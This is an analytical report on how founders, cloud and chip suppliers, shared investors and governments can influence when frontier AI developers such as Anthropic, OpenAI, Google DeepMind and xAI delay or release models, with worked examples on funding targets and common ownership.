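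DeepMind then spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Its founders reportedly suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. According to Fudzilla (2021), Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told staff in April 2021 that the talks had failed. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The board already included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join.

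A board of DeepMind's founders with sole control over AGI might well keep a dangerous system from Google, but a board of Google executives would be much less likely to do so. An outsider who had heard only about the founders' board would therefore have overestimated DeepMind's ability to refuse its parent company.

The long negotiations suggest that the 2014 agreement gave DeepMind less protection than it appeared to. If the founders had been confident of controlling their most dangerous systems, they would have had less reason to seek a new structure. They may also have wanted more freedom in ordinary research, which the agreement does not seem to have covered. The ethics board's special power applied only to AGI, so even under a strong agreement, somebody would first have had to decide that a system qualified. Google and DeepMind could easily have disagreed about that, and outsiders could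 not read the contract to find out whose judgment would prevail.

DeepMind's structure is very simple but opaque. The Future of Life Institute takes several paragraphs to describe the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, but describes Google DeepMind only as a "For-profit company (part of Google)". This is correct but is almost no help to an outsider trying to predict a release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, many important rights are in charters and agreements that the companies cannot easily change in secret, but a parent company can set up an internal review board, change its members or close it without asking shareholders. The membership reported in 2021 is therefore a weak guide to who reviews a new Gemini model now, especially since Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

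### Is a single founder easier to predict?

When one founder controls a company, outsiders know who would win a dispute. This is true of SpaceX and of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote through shares with extra votes. For either company, outsiders can ignore most of the questions that make Anthropic hard to assess, such as whether the founders agree or whether a trust has filled an empty board seat.

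xAI's history supports this view. In three years the company changed its legal form twice, bought a social network and became part of a rocket company, but Musk was in charge throughout. A forecaster who ignored the structure and assumed that Musk would get his way would have named the right decider every time. The company's approach to safety also seems fairly consistent. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in 2024 that xAI had published no substantial safety tests from before its releases, and in 2026 it was still selling modes with fewer restrictions. Someone who expected quick releases and light safeguards would probably have done well without reading a single charter.

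But knowing who decides is less useful if that person is hard to predict. Suppose a founder has a 30% chance of wanting to hold back a particular model. The best forecast is then 30%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). If a board of seven decides by majority, and each member independently has the same 30% chance of voting to hold the model back, the board will do so only about 13% of the time. That nearly halves the expected score, to about 0.11. A group can be easier to predict than any of its members because one person's unusual judgment rarely changes the result. Real directors influence one another, so the advantage would be smaller, and it would disappear if they all followed the chief executive.

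Musk's changes of mind about xAI's legal form, and his decision to rebuild the company a month after selling it to SpaceX, suggest that he can be erratic. But these were business decisions, and they do not show that he is equally changeable about safeguards. There are too few public cases of Musk or Zuckerberg deciding whether to delay a dangerous model to estimate how consistent either would be.

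A single controller also makes long-range forecasts less reliable. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026) asks whether Musk, then 54, will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of the trusts that hold his shares, and the prospectus does not name them. This matters little for the next version of Grok but a great deal to an insurer or regulator who wants to know how SpaceX will treat safety in ten years, because a new controller could change the company's approach without anyone else's vote.

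Outsiders may never learn that a larger company's AI unit delayed a model, no matter who controls the company. Securities law mainly requires listed companies to disclose what would matter to investors. A long delay to Anthropic's main model could affect the whole company's revenue, so its shareholders would expect an explanation. For Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, a similar delay might be too small to report. SpaceX combines Grok with the X social network in its AI segment, so if that segment's revenue fell, outsiders could not tell from the fall whether xAI had held back a model or X had lost advertisers. Forecasters may therefore conclude that a developer never delays models when it has done so privately.

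## What power do cloud and chip suppliers hold?

Cloud and chip suppliers have few votes in frontier developers, but they control the computing power that developers need to train and run models. Several also lend money to developers or own shares in them. Their contracts can make delaying a model expensive, and at least one developer agreed not to release models before its cloud partner could offer them too. There is much less evidence that a supplier has used its position to change a safety decision.

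### Contract terms that affect a release

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what FTC staff learned from documents up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised much of the evidence, so readers often learn that a contract term exists but not which companies agreed to it.

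One of these anonymous terms required at least one developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those it sold through its own service, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. Such a term could delay a release if the partner's engineers were not ready. Depending on its exact wording, it could also prevent a developer from launching cautiously by starting with its own service, where its staff can watch for misuse, and adding other clouds later. The FTC does not reveal whether the term applied to OpenAI or Anthropic.

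Some cloud companies could also influence their partners through advice. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer, and at least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. One had a right to give input on a subject that the FTC blacked out. A forecaster would treat a right to give input on model safety very differently from one on the location of data centres, and the subject could be either. The FTC says companies have used these rights to varying degrees.

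The developers promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds. According to public reports that FTC staff collected, Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. Much of the investment therefore amounted to computing power from a particular supplier rather than cash that Anthropic could spend anywhere. The cloud companies also risked less than the announced sums. One company noted internally that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

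According to the FTC, all five commissioners voted to publish, but two objected to the final part, on the partnerships' possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, welcomed the insights from company documents but advised readers to skip that part or read it very sceptically. In his view, a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions.

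How hard it is for a developer to change clouds is disputed, but some of the evidence is solid. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests it was still moving them 17 months later.

Holyoak (2025) shared Ferguson's concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* and suggested a future study of whether contracts between such companies contain design requirements that restrict free speech. A supplier could also use such requirements to insist on safeguards, so suppliers' influence need not always favour a faster release.

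### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Microsoft showed in November 2023 how much a supplier can do without a vote. Its offer to hire Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff was credible partly because it already ran OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so the staff could leave without starting again from nothing. In an interview quoted by the FTC and published the day OpenAI announced Altman's return, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed what would happen if OpenAI disappeared. "We have all of the rights to continue the innovation," he said, adding that Microsoft also had the people, the computing power and the data.

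Such rights could also reduce a board's power to withhold a model. If OpenAI's directors had stopped work on something they considered dangerous, Microsoft might have been able to continue with the same technology. The FTC does not give the licence details that would have determined whether Microsoft could release a model OpenAI was withholding.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. The October 2025 recapitalisation removed the cap, reportedly $92 billion, on its profits from OpenAI. Microsoft's 27% stake was valued at about $135 billion at the time. Without the cap, Microsoft has more to lose from anything that slows OpenAI's growth, including a long safety delay.

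When Taylor announced the recapitalisation, he did not mention Microsoft's licence or cloud contract. The FTC's evidence is about a year older than the recapitalisation, so the exclusivity and licence terms it describes may no longer be in force. Anthropic had to file its supplier contracts with the securities regulator for its listing, but OpenAI, as a private company, has not had to do so.

### Anthropic's money and its conditions

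Google and Amazon each own more than a tenth of Anthropic. For years, outsiders did not know the size of Google's stake. The New York Times' *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025) used documents from an antitrust case to show that it was 14%, with no voting rights or board seats. Any formal power Google has over Anthropic's decisions must therefore come mainly from its contracts.

Anthropic has promised to spend minimum amounts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computing power. The minimums are at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026).

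A guaranteed minimum payment gives the supplier less reason to object if Anthropic delays a model, because the supplier gets paid anyway. But Anthropic has more reason to avoid the delay, because it must keep paying while the new model earns nothing. A supplier can therefore affect a release through a contract signed years earlier, even if it never discusses the release with Anthropic.

Google also invests in Anthropic in stages. It bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. Access to this additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months and partly on conditions in certain contracts for computing power. Google can defer the money tied to revenue. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought another $10 billion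 of shares at the November listing, which reduced the remaining promise to $10 billion.

Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity rather than revenue. Delaying a finished model would not in itself cause Anthropic to miss a milestone, but slowing its expansion of computing capacity might. The offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to an Amazon quarterly report quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the listing counts as that event, Anthropic has until about May 2029.

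The agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%. Before the listing, the cap kept $6.2 billion of Amazon's interest-free loans from converting into shares. But each investor can waive its own cap, and after the listing Amazon held 14.6%. Amazon may have waived the limit, or the contract may count ownership differently. Either way, an outsider who read in October that Amazon could own at most 12% would have had the wrong figure by late November.

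Broadcom, which worked with Google on its specialised AI chips, leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. Rijo explains that Anthropic never receives this money in cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

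Anthropic could lose access to Broadcom's financing when it needed it most. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, describes Anthropic's warning that certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once while limiting its ability to pay with the financing notes. A safety delay would not cause a default by itself, but a developer already short of cash would have less room to delay for safety reasons.

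### A delay that misses a revenue target

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A developer earns $4 billion a month from its existing products and expects a new model to add $1 billion a month. An investor has promised $5 billion if the developer's revenue for the calendar year reaches $50 billion. Management plans to release the model on 1 October, but the safety team asks for two more months of testing.

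| | Release on 1 October | Release on 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from existing products | $48 billion | $48 billion |
| Revenue from the new model by 31 December | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Total for the year | $51 billion | $49 billion |
| $50 billion target | Met | Missed |
| New funding available on 31 December | $5 billion | None |

The delay costs the developer $2 billion in sales and leaves it without $5 billion of funding at the end of the year. The harm from the missing funding depends on what the investor is allowed to do next. If the investor must pay as soon as revenue over the previous 12 months reaches $50 billion, the money arrives at the end of January. Borrowing $5 billion elsewhere for that month at 9% a year would cost about $38 million, far less than the lost sales. If the investor can instead withdraw the offer, the developer has to raise $5 billion from others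 just after missing its target.

Anthropic's agreement with Google looks closer to the milder version because Google may defer the money. A deferral could still last a long time if the target rises faster than revenue.

The pressure also exists only when revenue is close to the target. If the developer's existing products earned $5 billion a month, it would pass $50 billion with or without the new model, and its finance chief could not cite the funding target when arguing with the safety team. Anthropic says it has exceeded Google's targets in the past, so they have probably given it little reason to hurry most releases.

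### What Anthropic blacked out

Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation for Anthropic because they do not know the targets. Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, a US disclosure rule, lets a company black out parts of a filed contract that it treats as private or confidential and that are not material (roughly, not important to investors). Rijo found that Anthropic used the rule to withhold the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, chip prices and several prices at which debts convert into shares.

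A revenue target may not matter to investors in a company worth more than a trillion dollars but still help someone forecast a release. The forecaster could learn that Anthropic is so far above the target that a delay would cost it no funding, or that the deadline falls two weeks after a planned launch, when management would be least willing to wait.

Suppliers' own filings fill few of the gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Google's parent, Alphabet, called Anthropic "a private company". *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, also by Cape Fear Advisors, notes that before the prospectus came out, Broadcom named Anthropic as a party to its computing deal but called it "a customer" when describing the financing.

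Amazon and Google are also missing from the parts of the prospectus where a reader would look for powerful shareholders. Anthropic defines its principal holders and related persons by their voting shares, which leaves out holders of Class N stock. This makes the prospectus harder to follow, but the facts are elsewhere in the document, whereas the targets are blacked out.

Even the published amounts are hard to follow, because they changed during 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) described an immediate $10 billion investment and another $30 billion that depended on performance. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a report about Anthropic's spending with Google. The figure for the Broadcom leases also grew between the first report and Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic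 compute contracts* (2026).

| Term | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Further investment promised by Google | $30 billion (Bloomberg, April) | $20 billion before the listing, $10 billion after it (Zinner) |
| Anthropic's spending on Google's cloud | $200 billion over five years (Reuters, May) | At least $121.3 billion over about seven years (Cape Fear Advisors) |
| Broadcom equipment leases | $125.2 billion (KSL, 1 October) | $161.2 billion (Rijo, 26 October) |

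Some of these figures may cover different agreements, as Zinner points out about Google's cloud. Google may also have paid part of the $30 billion in Anthropic's May funding round. GIC (2026), one of the round's lead investors, says the round included $15 billion of previously committed investment. Rijo says Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, which would match Zinner's account if it includes the $10 billion Google had already paid. A forecaster who took the earlier figures at face value would have overestimated both Google's influence over Anthropic's future funding and Anthropic's cloud bill.

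### Has a supplier changed a safety decision?

Neither the FTC's staff report nor the accounts of Anthropic's filings by Zinner, Rijo and Cape Fear Advisors document a supplier changing a safety decision. Zinner notes that a supplier may hold contractual rights without ever having used them to pressure Anthropic. The closest case is Microsoft's part in Altman's return to OpenAI, but a later review found that safety concerns had not caused his dismissal.

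However, these sources would probably miss many such cases. FTC staff were studying competition, and their evidence ends in September 2024. A prospectus describes rights and risks, not the conversations in which a supplier might ask for an earlier launch. Anthropic warns that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power, but it does not describe an incident.

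A supplier could also influence a developer without doing anything an outsider could document. Suppose a finance chief tells colleagues that a two-month delay would miss a funding target, and they shorten the tests to three weeks. The supplier's contract has changed the decision, but the supplier has asked for nothing and may not even know, so an outsider would find no veto or threatening letter.

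Suppliers that own shares in a developer have reasons to want caution as well as speed. Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Amazon would lose about $2.4 billion on paper if a delay reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, and about $48 billion if a disastrous release reduced it by 20%. On these figures, the delay would be worthwhile for Amazon if it prevented a disaster that had more than a 5% chance of happening. A supplier without shares has less reason to weigh these losses against each other, because it depends mainly on the developer's ability to keep paying.

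Suppliers may also know about delays that outsiders never hear of. The FTC found that one cloud company saw weekly data on its partner's revenue, and that another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for the infrastructure AI would need. A cloud company whose partner postpones a large order of computing power may be able to guess that a model is late. Outside assessors seldom have comparable information.

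### Non-voting shares and rival suppliers

Suppliers probably have limited power over Anthropic. Amazon and Google cannot vote against directors who delay a model. Anthropic can also choose among several suppliers. It sells Claude on all three major clouds and runs it on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which it manages as a single pool, Rijo reports. A supplier that threatened to withhold capacity would risk losing one of its largest customers to a competitor. The FTC notes that developers often have to rewrite software when they change chips, but Anthropic has already done much of that work by supporting four kinds.

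Anthropic also has far more cash than it did when Amazon and Google first invested. It had $131 billion before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Google's remaining $10 billion is about 4% of that total. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from 30 September 2026. With no revenue and no other costs, it could keep paying at that rate for more than three years. A missed funding target is therefore unlikely to alarm its management over the next few releases.

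Having several suppliers protects Anthropic less against the minimum payments, because it owes each supplier its minimum regardless of how much it uses the others. Zinner puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Anthropic can pay that only if its revenue keeps growing, so a long pause would be much harder to afford than a two-month delay. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. That could make it less dependent on cloud companies, but it would still need to buy chips.

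Switching suppliers also takes time when computing power is scarce. Anthropic rents Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX's subsidiary SpaceXAI and expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the first block of capacity could be gone by early April and the second by the end of May, before the long-term capacity meant to replace them arrives.

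Cancelling would be expensive for Musk, because the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment equals about 63% of SpaceX's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But it would also slow a direct competitor of Grok, which is a motive that a supplier without its own models would not have. After a cancellation, Anthropic might have to postpone a model because it lacked the computers to run it. Outsiders who did not know about the cancellation could easily mistake the delay for caution and expect the same caution with Anthropic's next model.

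## What happens when the same investors own stakes in rival developers?

Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of investment firms own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Economists call this common ownership. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it may want them to race less. It may also want both to grow as fast as possible. Most shared investors have too few votes to impose either preference. The predicted effect depends heavily on how much informal influence they have, which outsiders cannot see.

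### Who owns what

Some of the known ownership percentages come from company filings, while others are estimates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the figures for the two companies' stakes from Anthropic's final prospectus. Microsoft discloses its stake in OpenAI in its annual report. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, roughly estimated the stakes of OpenAI's other corporate shareholders and warned that repeated funding rounds and unusual contracts make such figures imperfect.

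Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest in Anthropic in late 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported the amounts. Both bought more non-voting shares in a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) put Nvidia's part at $10 billion. Nvidia also owns shares in SpaceX, xAI's parent company, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026) gives the number from a quarterly filing.

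WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) counted about 90 venture capital firms and other money managers that had invested in both companies. They made up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. Each investor counts equally in these figures, regardless of the size of its stake.

| Investor | Developer | Stake | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
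| Alphabet (Google) | Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | November 2026, Lichtenberg |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting; 23.6% if all its loans convert into shares | November 2026, Lichtenberg |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 1.8%; 5.9% if fully invested | March 2026, estimate by Siegler |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 25% | 30 June 2026, Microsoft |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion promised in 2025, plus shares bought at the listing; percentage unknown | November 2026, Fortune and Lichtenberg |
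| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 4% | March 2026, estimate by Siegler |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion promised in 2025, plus $10 billion of shares at the listing; percentage unknown | November 2026, Fortune and Technopolis News |
| Nvidia | xAI, through SpaceX | 130.5 million SpaceX shares; percentage unknown | 30 September 2026, EconoTimes |
| Sequoia Capital, Greylock, Founders Fund and others | OpenAI and Anthropic | Percentages unknown | June 2026, WIRED |

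Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop their own AI models, so they are both shareholders and competitors of the companies in the table.

Even a percentage from a prospectus can mislead, because it depends on which shares are counted. Amazon held 14.6% of the shares Anthropic had issued. At the offer price, that stake was worth about $161 billion, which is only 10.7% of the $1.5 trillion valuation Lichtenberg cites. The valuation presumably includes shares Anthropic has promised to employees and lenders but not yet issued. A similar difference in counting might explain how Amazon ended up above its 12% limit, which Lichtenberg says it chose not to waive for the listing.

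Nvidia's private investments are much harder to trace. Its quarterly accounts list a total of $47.9 billion for its stakes in mostly private companies on 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). It had promised another $25 billion to a group of companies that includes unnamed "AI model makers". The totals also change fast. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Nvidia spent nearly twelve times as much on such investments as it had a year earlier.

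Outsiders can learn more about Nvidia's stake in SpaceX because SpaceX is listed. Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026) reports the stake's value on 30 June as $21 billion. In February, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the combined value of SpaceX and xAI at $1.25 trillion. If SpaceX was worth at least that much in June, Nvidia owned no more than about 1.7% of it.

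Investors can also own part of a developer through another company. A fund that owns 8% of Alphabet has an indirect claim on about 1.1% of Anthropic (8% of Alphabet's 13.4% stake). The large index-fund managers own shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, so they have indirect stakes in several rival developers.

### How a shared owner could change a company's decisions

O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out the standard theory. It assumes that managers try to please their owners and give more weight to owners with more control. If some of company A's owners also own part of its rival B, A's managers will care a little about B's profit. They act as if they were maximising:

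A's profit + λ × B's profit

When λ is 0, the managers ignore B's profit. When λ is 1, they value B's profit as much as their own company's, as if the two had merged. When λ is 0.1, they would give up $10 million of their own company's profit only if this earned B more than $100 million.

The value of λ depends on A's owners:

λ = Σ γ(A) × β(B) ÷ Σ γ(A) × β(A)

Here γ(A) is an owner's control weight in A, or share of the influence over A's managers. β(A) and β(B) are the owner's shares of A's and B's profits, and Σ sums over all of A's owners. The top of the fraction measures how much A's owners, weighted by their influence, gain from B's profit, and the bottom measures how much they gain from A's.

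Suppose one investor owns 10% of both companies, and another owns 90% of A and none of B. The table shows how λ changes with the shared investor's control over A.

| Shared investor's control weight in A | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

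In this example, λ ranges from 0 to 1 even though nobody's shareholding changes. An outsider could know exactly who owns both companies and still be unable to say whether common ownership matters, because no shareholder register records how much A's managers listen to an investor with 10% of its shares.

### Shared investors have little formal control

The formula gives low values for the largest developers. At OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the directors. If that gives it all the control, λ is 0 unless the Foundation itself owns part of a rival, regardless of how large Microsoft's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are. Musk can choose every director of SpaceX, so Nvidia's shares give it no control there either. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic normally have no votes. Common ownership is thus easier to dismiss because of the same structures that make these companies hard to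 understand in other ways.

Readers could still disagree about λ in a case like Anthropic's, where the founders have 50.1% of the general vote and about 10% of the shares. Suppose a fund has 10% of the votes and profits of Anthropic and 10% of the profits of a rival, while thousands of small investors own the rest. If control is proportional to votes, λ is about 0.17, or 0.01 ÷ (0.0501 + 0.01), because each small investor has almost no influence. If control means being able to win a vote, founders who vote together have all of it and λ is 0. Readers could reach either answer from the same public facts, so better disclosure of shareholdings would not settle the disagreement.

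The theory also can't describe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust well, because the formula works only when the people in control share in a company's profits. The trust has no claim on any company's profits, so it adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of λ. If it had all the control, λ would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Investors can have influence beyond their votes. They had no right to reinstate Sam Altman in 2023, but their pressure helped bring him back. A venture capital firm that may fund the next round can probably get a meeting with the chief executive whatever its voting rights. Its control weight is therefore above 0, but an outsider has little basis for choosing between 0.01 and 0.2.

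### When one rival owns part of another

Google's stake in Anthropic can affect Google's own decisions even if it gives Google no control over Anthropic. Suppose a new Gemini model would earn Google $100 million by taking $100 million of profit from Anthropic. Because Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, its net gain would be about $87 million. Microsoft's net gain from taking the same amount from OpenAI would be about $75 million, but this figure is only approximate because Microsoft says its rights if OpenAI were liquidated differ from its ownership percentage.

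Google's stake in Anthropic gives it slightly less reason to compete hard with Anthropic. Anthropic receives nothing from Google's profits, so it has no similar reason to hold back. An outsider who knew only that the companies were linked might expect both to compete less.

Google also has a financial interest in Anthropic beyond its shares, because it rents computing power to Anthropic and keeps a fee when its cloud customers buy Claude. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Microsoft similarly recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026.

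Anthropic expects competition from its own investors. Lichtenberg quotes its warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic warns that they may serve their own computing needs first and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. This is consistent with the theory, because Google would still keep most of the profit in the Gemini example.

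### Would shared owners slow a race?

Developers that race to release models may cut back on safety work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which developers have less incentive to be careful when being first is more valuable. An investor with equal stakes in every competitor cares much less about which one is first.

Suppose developer A is considering delaying a model by two months. The delay would cost it $2 billion of profit, of which $1.5 billion would go to its rival B. It would also reduce the chance of a serious accident by half a percentage point, and an accident would cost each company $60 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions.

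| Effect of the delay on the investor | Owns 10% of A only | Owns 10% of A and 10% of B |
|---|---|---|
| Profit A loses | −$200 million | −$200 million |
| Profit B gains | None | +$150 million |
| Lower risk of an accident | +$30 million | +$60 million |
| Total | −$170 million | +$10 million |

The investor in A alone would oppose the delay, and the shared investor would narrowly support it. The shared investor's support depends on A's customers switching to B. If they waited for A's model and B gained nothing, the shared investor would lose $140 million and oppose the delay too.

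*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three parts of the threshold at which developers race: impatience for future rewards, the danger each developer creates for others, and the contest between them. Common ownership should weaken the contest and make owners partly account for the danger to rivals. It would not make owners more patient, and they would still ignore harm to people outside the companies unless it led to lawsuits, lost sales or regulation.

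Shared investors may instead speed up every developer they hold a stake in. Nvidia sells chips to many of them, and a slower race would probably reduce those sales. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres that an OpenAI affiliate plans to rent in Ohio. In return, the site will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia would have to pay if the affiliate defaulted in certain ways, so it has a strong interest in OpenAI earning enough to cover the rent. A table of shareholdings would show Nvidia's 4% stake in OpenAI but not the guarantee, which is a much larger exposure.

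Shared investors can also keep more companies competing. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were relying more on the same investors to meet their huge need for capital. If investors had kept to the old custom of backing only one competitor, at least one developer might have had to grow more slowly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts spending towards speed. Common ownership could therefore soften competition between existing developers while also funding more competitors.

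I would put more weight on the push for growth, at least for suppliers.

Nvidia and the cloud companies earn money directly when developers expand, while any benefit they would get from less intense competition between developers is indirect and uncertain. The balance of incentives is less clear for a venture capital firm, which sells neither chips nor computing power.

### What shared investors know

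A shared investor could help rivals slow down together if it knew how far each had progressed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a safe pace, because neither can be sure that the other is not secretly ahead.

OpenAI has tried to stop investors from playing this role. According to Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*, Altman acknowledged telling investors that they would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they made "non-passive investments" in its rivals. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic that seeks influence over Anthropic would therefore lose information that would help it coordinate the two, while staying passive would leave it with little influence over Anthropic.

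Developers can also coordinate without their investors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that developers could avoid a race to the bottom by working together on safety research. Outsiders could see a published agreement of this kind far more easily than a private request from a shareholder.

### The dispute over airline tickets

The best-known evidence that common ownership changes companies' behaviour comes from American airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that fares were about 3% to 7% higher on routes where the competing airlines had more owners in common. To check whether something else was raising both fares and common ownership, they studied BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors in 2009. The deal combined two large sets of airline shares for reasons that had little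 to do with ticket prices.

Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone disagree in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The usual measure of common ownership combines investors' stakes with each airline's share of passengers on a route. They found that the measure's link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership or control. Passenger shares can change with fares for many other reasons, so the original result may have had little to do with investors.

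Critics also doubt that a fund manager with shares in thousands of companies would tell an airline what to charge on a particular route. Supporters reply that shared investors could affect fares without giving such instructions, because airline managers may compete less hard when their largest shareholders do not press them to take customers from rivals.

Even if the airline result is right, it may be weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. The airlines' large investors had votes, while most of the corporate investors that Anthropic shares with rivals do not. Airline researchers also failed to agree even though they could compare prices on thousands of routes over many years, and developers' safety decisions offer far fewer cases to compare.

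### Why evidence about AI investors is scarce

Competition authorities could have uncovered more about investors' influence, but several examined only whether the investors had control. Tech Policy Press argues that because merger law is based on control, it doesn't capture partial stakes, computing agreements and access close to the board. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic did not count as mergers. Germany's reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI. These decisions show only that the legal test was not met, so the investors may still have had influence.

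Competition experts and safety assessors may also judge the same evidence differently. ProMarket warns that a "knot" of investments among AI companies threatens the benefits of competition. If shared investors persuaded two developers to release models more slowly, a competition authority might consider that harmful, while a safety assessor might welcome it. Investors who did this would have good reason not to disclose it.

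Common ownership is only one possible reason for rival developers to delay models at the same time. They could also be responding to a newly discovered danger, a government request or a shortage of chips. A delay at one company that mainly benefits another with the same investors would point more strongly to those investors' influence, but outsiders would still need evidence that they had a say in the decision.

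## How do governments influence developers, with or without shares?

Governments can influence an AI developer by investing in it, by holding special shares or board seats, or through laws and requests that don't require a stake. The clearest interventions of 2026 did not involve shares. In June, US officials caused Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks and OpenAI to limit the release of another. Chinese government bodies own parts of several developers, but there is little public evidence connecting those stakes to safety decisions.

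### State investors and special shares in China

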